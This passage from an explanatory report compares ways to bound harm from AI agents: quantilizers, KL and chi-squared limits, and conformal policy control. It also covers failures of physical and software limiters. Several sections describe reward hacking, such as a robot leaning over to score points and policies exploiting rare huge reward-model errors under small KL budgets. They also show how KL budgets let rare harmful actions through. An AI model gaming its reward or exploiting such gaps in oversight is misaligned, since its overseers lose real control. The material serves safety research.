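Chen's limiter needs an estimate of each action's risk, and nobody has a good one for unfamiliar actions. Another approach starts from a policy that people already trust and limits how far a new system's behavior may differ from it, so nobody has to judge actions one by one. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The refund shop, for example, might have years of records of its human clerks' decisions. If those decisions rarely cause harm, an agent that decides almost as the clerks do should rarely cause harm either. Conservative bandits also rely on a trusted baseline, but they compare earnings rather than actions.

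How well harm can be bounded by limiting a system's departure from a trusted one depends heavily on how the designer measures that departure. Two limits that allow the same overall change can differ by a factor of more than a billion in how often they allow a very rare action.

### Choosing among the best trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the problem with a program told to win money on the stock market, which may cause a crash because nobody told it not to. A quantilizer chooses less aggressively:

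1. List the actions the trusted policy might take, with their probabilities.
2. Rank them by the score the system is trying to raise.
3. Keep the best fraction *q*, such as the top 1 percent.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Its expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/*q* times the trusted policy's, even for kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. If clerks cause an average of 2 cents of unnoticed harm per refund, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes an average of at most 2 dollars per refund.

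*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. In a heap of 10,000, a quantilizer that picks at random from the best-looking 1 percent has at most a 1 percent chance of picking the rotten one. A system that always takes the best-looking apple is certain to pick the rotten one if that one looks best.

The shop has to count harms without subtracting hidden benefits. If the clerks' unnoticed harms and benefits cancel out, their average looks harmless, but a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilization gives no guarantee about overall performance if there is no limit on the hidden benefits or harms.

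Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but scored points for leaning forward, and a system trained only on the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat systems trained only on the score in all three tasks. Compared with imitating the human demonstrations, they did much better on the hopping task at *q* = 0.01 but somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theory offers a guarantee.

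The bound weakens over repeated decisions if the harm requires a particular combination of actions. The factors then multiply, so two decisions at *q* = 0.01 allow 10,000 times the trusted policy's harm. If each decision causes its own separate harm, the factor of 100 still applies to the total. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans instead of single steps avoids the multiplication, but it has far more possibilities to rank.

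### Measuring the difference in nats

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one policy differs from another. For each action, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes it, then average over the actions the new policy takes:

KL = sum over all actions of P × ln(P / Q)

Here P is the action's probability under the new policy and Q is its probability under the trusted one. If clerks give refunds and coupons equally often, and the agent gives refunds 90 percent of the time and coupons otherwise, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats.

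A system that always chooses an action the trusted policy takes once in 100 times has a KL divergence from that policy of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. If the trusted policy takes the action once in a trillion times, the divergence is about 28 nats. The second action is ten billion times rarer, but the divergence is only six times as large.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. But a system with a 4.6-nat budget can instead act like the trusted policy most of the time and use the whole budget to make one rare action more likely. The table shows how often a system can take such an action under each kind of limit, with each limit set to the value the quantilizer itself reaches. The chi-squared divergence averages the squares of the relative changes in probability, so it increases far more than KL when a rare action becomes common.

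| Trusted policy's chance of the action | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 0.00000001% |
| Chi-squared budget of 99 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% | 18% |

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves limits on how likely a system can make an action that the trusted system takes with small probability δ. Under a fixed chi-squared budget, the limit is proportional to √δ, whereas under a fixed KL budget it is proportional to 1/ln(1/δ), which hardly shrinks as δ falls. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that plan with learned rewards, cites earlier work showing that chi-squared penalties give guarantees that KL penalties can't.

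### The proposal to limit impact with KL

The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes running a powerful model of unknown safety alongside a weaker one that people believe is harmless. A program blends their probabilities for each next word, giving the powerful model only as much weight as a limit on KL divergence from the weaker model allows. The safety argument relies on the data processing inequality, which implies that if the model affects the world only through its output, the KL divergence between the probabilities of future events can't exceed the KL divergence between the output probabilities.

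The post compares a KL limit with a limit on how much text a model can send. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs only one bit of information, but a usable answer takes a dozen words. A cap on text tight enough to restrict the model to one bit would make the model useless. A KL limit lets the model write ordinary sentences because it counts only what the weaker model would not have written.

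The post concedes that the chance of catastrophe grows in direct proportion to the KL divergence allowed, while the reward may grow more slowly, and that a low chance of catastrophe under the weaker model gives only a weak bound for the blend. A reply objects that "logs make even huge numbers small", so even if the safe model has a one in a trillion chance of stabbing someone, the penalty is only the logarithm of a trillion.

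The reply suggests restricting the powerful model to the safe model's most likely actions, which together make up 98 percent of its probability, so that a deadly action with a chance of 1 percent or less would be impossible. This works only if the deadly action falls in the excluded 2 percent. If the safe model gives each of 200 actions an equal 0.5 percent chance, the rule keeps 196 of them, very possibly including the deadly one, which the powerful model could then choose every time.

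A limit on each word also allows large departures over long outputs. At 0.1 nats per word, a 300-word answer can depart from the safe model by 30 nats, enough to always produce a text that the safe model would write less than once in a trillion tries.

### KL limits in training

Developers mostly use KL limits while training a model, not while it acts. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn more reward, using data from the policy's recent behaviour. Those data are a poor guide to how a very different policy would perform, so each adjustment has to be small. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* traces the development of these methods. Trust region policy optimization (2015) limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. Proximal policy optimization (2017) gets a similar effect more simply, by limiting how much an update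 can gain from changing any action's probability.

These are rate limits on learning, and a long series of small steps can still lead far from the start. Developers who train language models on human feedback have therefore often added a second limit. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then maximises

reward − β × KL from the starting model

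Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first project to train language models this way set a target KL divergence and used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2 percent per update to stay near it. Later projects mostly used a small fixed β.

A fixed β penalizes departure from the trusted system but does not cap it. The ideal policy under this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores 2.8 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of more than a trillion.

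Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves further from its starting point. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

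The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. One method they tested was best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its true reward followed the curve

true reward = a × d − b × d², where d = √KL

The curve peaks at some distance and returns to zero at twice that distance, much as a gambler's growth rate falls when bets exceed the Kelly fraction. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 (10 nats). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found over-optimisation in methods that don't train a separate reward model.

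Two other results count against using KL as a safety budget. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement, so a number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Adding a KL penalty gave no better true reward at a given KL distance than training without one, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this second result may depend on their settings.

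### When errors are rare but enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

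Suppose the starting model has a chance of 1/t² of writing an answer that the reward model overrates by *t* points. To raise its average score by 10 points, a new policy can write such an answer with probability 10/t and otherwise act exactly as before:

| Size of the error (points) | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the policy must exploit it | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
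| KL used, heavy-tailed errors | 0.08 | 0.00015 | 0.0000002 |
| KL used, light-tailed errors | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |

With heavy tails, larger errors allow the same gain with less KL divergence, so the score can rise without limit while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so people get no benefit from the higher score. In the light-tailed row, the starting chance of the answer is e^(−t), and the policy's KL divergence is always about 10 nats.

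Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to better answers if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. However, they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

They also tested two real reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for text that would get an undeservedly high score from one of them, the best they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Training also won't necessarily find the policies in the proof, and capping the reward rules them out. The proof does show that a small KL divergence is no evidence of safety unless somebody has checked the reward for huge errors, but for these reasons it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots fail this way.

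### How much departure the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the KL budget should grow with the number of human comparisons, *M*. In their model, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of KL and ln M)

The budget should therefore be about ln *M* nats, where *M* is the number of comparisons. A larger budget risks over-optimisation, while some of the information in the comparisons goes unused if the budget is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats, and going from 300,000 to 3 million raises the possible improvement by about 9 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The rule concerns average quality, so it can't be used to decide how many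 nats are safe when a single answer could be disastrous.

KL is a better guide to gradual damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the KL between a retrained model and its original, measured on the new task, determines how much of its earlier abilities the model forgets. But *ARMOR* (2026) found a weakness in the usual KL penalty during long training runs. The penalty discourages a model from writing what the original rarely would, but hardly discourages it from dropping things the original did well. A model can therefore narrow down to a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the original sometimes used them.

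Several developers have removed the penalty for departing from the trusted model. According to Lambert, the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 train without one. So does TMax, a system for command-line agents that Lambert helped build, because a small penalty lowered the reward, although it made training collapses less severe. These projects train largely on tasks that a program can check, where over-optimisation is less of a problem. They still limit how far the model drifts from the version that produced its latest training data, which restricts the rate of drift but not the total.

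*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a broader reason for doubt. It predicts that making a system optimise less hard would restrict useful planning as much as harmful planning, so the safety gained would not justify the loss of performance.

### Setting the limit from safe data

All these methods leave someone to choose the limit, whether *q*, β or a number of nats. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the user state an acceptable rate of harm instead, and calculate the limit from records of a safe policy. They cap how many times more likely the new policy may make any action, the same ratio that a quantilizer caps:

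1. Collect actions taken by the safe policy and note which ones caused harm.
2. Start with a very low cap, which makes the new policy almost identical to the safe one.
3. Estimate the harm at that cap by giving each past action a weight, according to how much more often the new policy would take it.
4. Add one imaginary action that has the largest weight and causes the greatest possible harm.
5. Raise the cap until the estimate would exceed the acceptable rate, then stop.

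The order matters. If the program tried every cap and picked the most permissive one that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose harm the data happened to understate. The imaginary action keeps a short record from justifying a big change. In a simplified case with no harm on record and an acceptable rate of 5 percent, the limits are:

| Clean actions on record | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
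| How many times as often the new policy may take any action | 1.6 | 16 | 158 |

The new policy may depart from the trusted one in proportion to the evidence. If 20 of 1,000 past actions caused harm, and the new policy favours exactly those actions, it is allowed to take them only about 2.4 times as often as before.

Prinster and colleagues prove that

average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the acceptable rate, B is the greatest possible harm from one action, and ε measures how much the cap would change if one record were replaced by another. With α at 5 percent, B at 1 and ε at 0.01, the bound is just under 6 percent.

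The proof assumes that the safe policy meets the acceptable rate, that harm has a known maximum, and that the kinds of situation stay the same. The program must also be able to calculate both policies' probabilities. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the software approximates them, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

The team tested the method on choosing training data for three prediction tasks, with an acceptable violation rate of 20 percent. It kept violations at that level while prediction errors fell, sometimes below those of the unrestricted policy. In a harder test, a small language model designed sequences for problems that imitate the structure of protein design. Without the limit, over 80 percent of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. When the acceptable rate was set above 60 percent, violations stayed within it, and results improved slightly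 because the model wasted fewer attempts. A third experiment, on medical answers, filtered out doubtful claims and did not test the policy limit. The first two experiments are good evidence that the method can hold an average violation rate, but they don't test it on serious harm, because a violation only wasted an attempt.

### When the trusted policy is safe enough

Limits on departure work best when the trusted policy's harm is small, frequent enough to measure, and spread over many actions. A shop whose clerks make 50-dollar mistakes can estimate the average loss from its records and decide whether it can afford 10 or 100 times that amount.

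The trusted policy also has to be available to the software. Nobody can write down a clerk's exact probabilities, so developers train a model to imitate the clerk. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a KL limit measured from such an imitator is weaker than one measured from the person. The imitator is uncertain about what the clerk would never do, so it gives strange actions a small probability, and a system can exploit those small probabilities while adding little to its KL. The paper proposes an imitator that gives low probabilities whenever it is uncertain and requests human help when too little probability is left over. The drawback is that people may have to keep answering these requests.

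No method here makes the risk of a rare catastrophe acceptable if the trusted policy's chance of causing it is unknown. Suppose that chance is one in a billion per decision. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could raise it to one in 10 million, and an agent that makes a million decisions a year would then have up to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every year. By the rule of three, establishing that the trusted policy's chance is as low as one in a billion would take 3 billion decisions without a catastrophe. If people can name the catastrophic action in advance, banning it is safer and requires no such record.

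## When does the limiter itself cause the failure?

The limits at Knight Capital and Citigroup failed by letting orders through, but a limiter can also do harm by acting. A limiter inside an aircraft's control loop adds delay, which can make the aircraft uncontrollable. When many firms follow similar limits, they may all have to sell at once. And because a limiter usually sits in front of all the other services, a bug in it can take down services that are working properly.

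### How a rate limit adds delay

In a modern fighter, a computer turns the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces, the movable panels that steer the aircraft. The hydraulics that move these surfaces have a maximum speed, and designers often set a slightly lower limit in software to protect them. Gentle commands never reach the software limit, but when a command changes faster than it allows, the surface falls behind.

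Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive how far behind it falls when a pilot moves the stick steadily back and forth:

1. The command is A sin(ωt). It changes fastest, at a rate of Aω, as it passes through the middle.
2. If Aω is well above the limit R, the surface moves at R all the time, first one way and then the other, so its path is a triangle wave.
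3. The surface takes a quarter of a cycle, π/(2ω), to get from the middle to its peak. The peak is therefore πR/(2ω).
4. The surface always moves towards the commanded position, so it turns round only when the two meet. By then the command has passed its own peak and come back down to A cos(φ), where φ is the lag.
5. Setting the two heights equal gives cos(φ) = πR/(2Aω).

The lag is therefore

φ = arccos(πR / (2Aω))

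The formula applies when the fastest commanded rate is at least about 1.9 times the limit. Below that, the surface catches up with the command for part of each cycle and the lag is smaller.

| Fastest commanded rate ÷ limit | 2 | 2.22 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag (a full cycle is 360°) | 38° | 45° | 58° | 72° | 81° |

A control loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can take before its oscillations stop dying out. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives a typical margin of 45 degrees for an unstable fighter such as Saab's Gripen. Commanding a control surface to move at 2.2 times its rate limit adds enough lag to use up that margin, and effectively reduces the surface's movement to 57 percent of what was commanded. A weaker response can help steady a stable aircraft, but an unstable one needs both a minimum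 gain and a short delay, so the reduced movement and the added lag both make it harder to stabilize.

The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, ran into this on its first flight, on 8 June 1959. Scott Crossfield was gliding in to land when the nose began to swing up and down about once every 1.9 seconds. The tail surfaces could turn at no more than 15 degrees per second, and the flight record shows them tracing a triangle wave. For that cycle, the formula gives these lags:

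| Commanded swing each way | 3° | 6° | 9° | 12° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest commanded rate (degrees per second) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Lag from the rate limit | none | small | 38° | 53° | 62° |

Doubling the swing from 6 to 12 degrees increases the lag from almost nothing to more than a typical fighter's whole margin. A pilot who feels the aircraft respond late may also push harder than necessary, which makes the swing larger and the lag longer. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation, although the aircraft's delayed response also contributes to it.

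Standard stability checks rate the X-15 as safe from pilot-induced oscillations because they ignore the rate limit on its control surfaces. In *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021) calculated that without this limit, the aircraft becomes unstable only if the pilot's gain exceeds 7.1. With the limit, small disturbances still die out below 7.1, but from a gain of 2.4 upwards, a large enough disturbance causes a lasting oscillation. Faster control surfaces don't change the 2.4 threshold, but a larger disturbance is then needed to start the oscillation, and the oscillation is more violent.

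Some aircraft are less sensitive to rate limits. In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried seven limits, from 157 down to 10 degrees per second, on an aircraft that could imitate other designs. One design was stable because of its shape, and none of the three pilots reported an oscillation in it even at the strictest limit. A limit of 30 slightly improved their ratings by softening an abrupt response. Another design flew just as well without a limit, but only because a computer kept correcting its unstable airframe. Every stricter limit produced at least one growing oscillation. In one run without a limit, this design's control surfaces moved slower than 20 degrees per second more than 90 percent of the time, yet a limit of 20 made it unflyable.

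Seven pilots later flew the unstable design in a ground simulator with a limit of 20, and six lost control. The seventh flew it twice without trouble because their gentle corrections never reached the limit. A manufacturer that tested with only that pilot might have missed the problem and built the aircraft.

### The Gripen crashes

On 8 August 1993, a Gripen was performing over the Stockholm Water Festival. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, reconstructs what happened as the pilot rolled out of a slow turn:

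1. The pilot pushed the stick to the right, briefly as far as it would go. This activated a function meant to keep the surfaces from reaching the end of their travel. For a moment the nose didn't drop as commanded, so the pilot pushed the stick further forward.
2. The aircraft rolled past level. The pilot's correction drove the surfaces at their maximum rate, the aircraft responded later and later, and an oscillation built up in both roll and pitch.
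3. The pilot pulled back hard to level off. Because of the delays, the automatic stabilisation was pushing the same way at that moment, and the nose shot up.
4. The surfaces couldn't move fast enough to stop it, and the aircraft stalled.

The aircraft went out of control about 2.5 seconds after the roll-out began, and the warning appeared too late for recovery. The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in central Stockholm. About 15 people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

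The recordings show that the surfaces reached their maximum rate and that the resulting delays contributed to the oscillation. *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators* (Hess and Snell, 1997) is more tentative, linking rate limits to the crash with a "possibly". The limit was not the only problem, because the protective function had already confused the pilot, who was also flying lower and at a steeper angle to the airflow than the display plan allowed. SHK had also heard criticism of the stick's design but could not determine what its faults were.

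The evidence of rate limiting in the other Gripen crash, during a landing in February 1989, is weaker. SHK attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. *The Gripen*, by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum, says that the pilot and the control system came to oppose each other in the 1989 crash. That would fit a rate-limited oscillation, and Klyde and Mitchell classify the crash as one, but other kinds of delay could produce the same effect.

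### The YF-22 crash

The YF-22, a prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California in 1992. Its rate limit made an oscillation worse but didn't start it. *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (Dornheim, 1992) summarises the Air Force investigation, which found that nothing on the aircraft had malfunctioned.

During a low pass over the runway, the pilot raised the landing gear while holding the stick fully forward. Raising the gear switched the aircraft to more sensitive controls, so the same stick position now commanded a pitch rate four times as high. To prevent a sudden jerk, the software added a temporary nose-up correction. When the pilot released the stick a fifth of a second later, that correction pushed the nose up unexpectedly. The pilot countered by pushing the stick fully forward, the control surfaces reached their software limit of 60 degrees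 per second, and the aircraft hit the runway about eight seconds later.

Even without the limiter, the response lagged by 0.55 seconds, half of the 1.1-second cycle. A lag of half a cycle turns every correction into a push in the wrong direction. The rate limit added another 0.3 seconds. Simulator tests produced similar oscillations, which died out quickly if the pilot let go of the stick. The pilot in the real aircraft was 40 feet above the ground and thought something had broken.

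### Limiters that reverse on time

An ordinary rate limiter keeps moving the surface towards the commanded position even after the command has reversed. Suppose the limit is 15 degrees per second, and a command rises at 30 degrees per second for one second, then falls at 15 degrees per second. After the first second, the command is at 30 degrees and the surface is at 15. The surface keeps rising for another half-second, until the two meet at 22.5 degrees.

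A limiter could instead copy only the command's direction and speed. The surface would then reverse as soon as the command did, but when the command returned to zero, the surface would be at minus 15 degrees instead of zero.

Hess and Snell simulated a limiter of this kind, and it reduced the added delay from 0.55 to 0.12 seconds. They had to change the controller to remove the remaining position error, and this change slightly reduced its stability margin even when nothing reached the limit.

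Phase-compensated limiters are a compromise. Saab's design, which followed the Gripen crashes, feeds a filtered signal back into the limiter so that the surface reverses almost as soon as the command does. Rapid components of the command bypass the compensation. Klyde and Mitchell report that the design adds some delay but passed simulator and flight tests and went into production Gripens. A US Navy version, which reverses the surface whenever it is at its limit and moving against the command, was sensitive to noise and tended to drift away from the right position. In *Phase compensation design for prevention of PIO due to actuator rate saturation*, Alcalá, Gordillo and Aracil stopped the X-15's oscillation in simulation and found that stronger compensation makes the loop more robust but its ordinary responses worse. Klyde and Mitchell regard all these filters as a "patch" for an aircraft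 that needs more than its surfaces can deliver.

### Many funds under one rule

In markets, a limit that protects one firm can become dangerous when many firms use it. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day fall. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a trading rule meant to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. In one version, the fund may hold shares worth three times its cushion, the amount by which its value exceeds the floor. The cushion is a risk budget, and the permitted holding shrinks with it.

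Suppose that all the insured funds together have 100 billion dollars and a floor of 80 billion. Their cushion is 20 billion, so they hold 60 billion in shares and the rest in cash. Bad news then lowers share prices by 5 percent. The funds lose 3 billion, which leaves a cushion of 17 billion and permits 51 billion of shares. They still hold 57 billion, so they must sell 6 billion. If each billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5 percent, these sales cause a further fall, which forces further sales:

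| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in prices | 5% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Forced sales (billions of dollars) | 6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Prices end about 10 percent lower, twice the original fall. If buyers are frightened and each billion of sales instead lowers prices by 1 percent, the same news leads to a 26 percent fall. One small fund following the rule would hardly move prices.

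A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady put much of the blame for the 1987 crash on selling of this kind. US shares had fallen about 10 percent in the three trading days before the crash on Monday. In its January 1988 report, the task force estimated that this fall called for at least $12 billion of portfolio-insurance sales, but less than $4 billion had gone through by Friday evening. Traders who understood the rule knew that more sales were coming and could sell first.

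But portfolio insurance can't explain the whole crash. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that all of them fell that month, most by more than 20 percent, although few had much portfolio insurance. US shares had also lost more than a fifth of their value in two days in October 1929, without any such programs. Other economists point to rising interest rates, a disappointing trade deficit and a tax proposal that would have discouraged takeovers, though none of this was new on the Monday. Robert Shiller surveyed investors straight after the crash and found that they were reacting mainly to the price falls themselves, which is also a self-reinforcing loop but doesn't require a trading rule.

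In Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland's 1990 model, even modest sales triggered by portfolio insurance can cause a crash if other investors mistake them for sales by people acting on bad news. Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he had a stake in the argument. Portfolio insurance probably made the 1987 crash worse in the United States, but it is unlikely to have caused the worldwide fall.

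### Limits that tighten when markets move

Banks' risk limits could create a similar loop. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in 100. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percent, that loss is 2.33 percent, and a value-at-risk limit of 10 million dollars allows a position of 429 million. If the standard deviation doubles, the same limit allows only 215 million. A bank at its limit must then sell half its position, even if it hasn't lost anything.

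If many banks sell at once, prices move more, which tightens every bank's limit again. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, because the traders' own reactions create it. The theory applies only when many banks are close to their limits at the same time. A bank using only half of its limit would not have to sell when its measured risk doubled, and investors without such limits, such as a pension fund with no need for cash, could buy what the other banks had to sell.

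### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the sender has permission and hasn't exceeded its quota. On 12 June 2025, this program crashed in every region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report:

1. On 29 May, Google began releasing code for some extra quota checks, region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release.
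2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody or something inserted a policy with blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds.
3. The new code couldn't handle a blank field. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google had released the code in stages but released the data that would trigger it all at once. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In larger ones, such as us-central1, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all depended on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers resolved this partly by limiting the rate at which new copies were created.

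*Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, found disruptions at many services, including Spotify and Fitbit. The company's tests of Spotify kept returning "unauthorized" errors, probably because some copies of Service Control treated a blank policy as a refusal. Google's public status page depended on the same infrastructure, so customers got the first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

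Protective software has failed at Google since then. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change disabled part of the safety filter that serves all its Gemini models, and customers had more errors than usual for almost two hours. On 20 October 2026, a British data centre lost main power. The program that should have started the generators detected voltage on a second cable, which staff had disconnected for repairs, and therefore didn't start them. It also blocked the staff's attempt to switch supplies remotely, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

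### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overload can sustain itself after its original cause is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. Amazon's server manager was in a similar state during the October 2025 outage.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps. The server recovered after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30.

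Suppose a server can clear 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. If demand jumps to 65, the queue grows by 30 per step. After four steps it reaches 120, and it drains once demand returns to 30. After six steps it reaches 180 and never drains, because clients send every request at least twice when the queue exceeds 140, the number the server can clear in four steps. The 30 new requests per step then become 60 or more, and the server wastes much of its capacity on requests it has already answered.

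Allowing each request only one retry would not solve this, since the load of 60 would still exceed the capacity of 35. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that a finite number of retries doesn't remove the danger. Limiting total retries with a token bucket that new requests refill works better. If clients may send one retry for every ten new requests, the load is 33 and the queue shrinks by two per step.

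Exponential backoff also eliminated the failure in the simulated system. With this method, a client waits longer after each failed attempt, typically twice as long. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer new requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting.

Backoff alone doesn't help much when thousands of programs fail at the same moment, because they all wait the same amount of time and then retry together. Suppose 10,000 restarting programs each need one response from a database that can handle 500 requests per second. If they all send their requests at once, the last response takes 20 seconds, and many programs will time out and retry. If each program first waits a random time of up to a minute, about 167 requests arrive per second, a third of what the database can handle. Service Control lacked this kind of random delay in June 2025.

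### Designing limiters that do less harm

Designers of a limiter inside a control loop should compare its limit with the fastest change the system might demand in an emergency, which is hard to estimate from normal operation. If that rate could approach twice the limit, they need a higher limit, a gentler controller or a limiter that reverses promptly. Tests should include large disturbances and aggressive operators.

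A limiter that queues approved actions can cause a failure by releasing them after they are no longer needed. Suppose an AI agent orders 100 extra servers, and the limiter releases ten an hour. After three hours, demand drops and the agent cancels the order. If the cancellation joins the back of the queue, the limiter keeps adding servers for another seven hours. The limiter should process the cancellation first and discard the 70 servers still in the queue.

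When many firms share a rule, somebody has to add up what they would all do at once. A regulator could total how much every firm would have to sell after a 10 percent fall and compare that with what buyers normally absorb. Giving firms different thresholds, or several days to get back under a limit, would spread out the sales. In the example of the insured funds, halving the effect of each sale on prices reduced the total fall from 26 to 10 percent. But a fund that waits to sell may drop below its floor. If Gennotte and Leland are right, funds could also help by announcing automatic sales in advance, so that nobody mistakes them for a sign of bad news.

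After the June outage, Google promised to roll out policy data gradually, as it already did with code, and to add random delays to its retries. Engineers can also look for overload traps before an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable to them.

Google also decided that Service Control should "fail open", letting requests through when a check breaks. Citigroup's limiter needed the opposite rule. An hour without quotas may use up some of Google's spare capacity, but a bank can't take back shares it has already sold. The choice can differ even within one program. Service Control can safely skip a broken quota check for a while, but if it skipped a broken permission check, strangers could read customers' private data.

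## Which harms get past a budget that works as designed?

The Gripen's rate limit and Google's quota checker themselves caused harm. A budget can also let serious harm through even when it counts correctly and blocks actions on time, because it limits only some of the ways harm can happen.

### A single irreversible action

A rate limit spreads harm over time, which helps only if the harm builds up over many actions. Suppose the shop's refund agent can also export customer records. Even a bucket that holds one token and refills once a year allows one export, which is enough to publish 100,000 addresses.

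A lower export rate makes accidental leaks rarer. If one export in 1,000 goes to the wrong place, an agent that makes 20 exports a day will leak the records after about 50 days on average, and one that makes one a month will take about 83 years. But at either rate, an attacker who has hijacked the agent needs only one export to steal the records.

The safest response is to remove the permission. Requiring more tokens for an export than the bucket can hold has the same effect. If the agent needs the action, the shop can make it reversible for a while, by holding each export for a day before release or keeping deleted tables in an archive for a month. The hold must last longer than staff take to notice a mistake, and somebody has to tell them about the hold. Google's faulty quota cut did not take effect for weeks, but nobody knew to object during that time.

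### Rare losses that an average hides

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 actions a month and lose 10 dollars per action on average.

| | Frequent small mistakes | Rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | 1 action in 5 loses $50 | 1 action in 100,000 loses $1 million |
| Average loss per month | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Months without any loss | almost none | 99% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of months | $11,700 | $1 million |

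Both agents would fit within a monthly budget of 12,000 dollars in average losses. The first would almost never lose more than that in a month. The second would lose at least 83 times that amount in one month out of 100, which would bankrupt a small shop.

The second agent looks even better if the shop judges by past records. It has a 90 percent chance of causing no losses in its first ten months, in which case the shop would estimate its average loss at zero.

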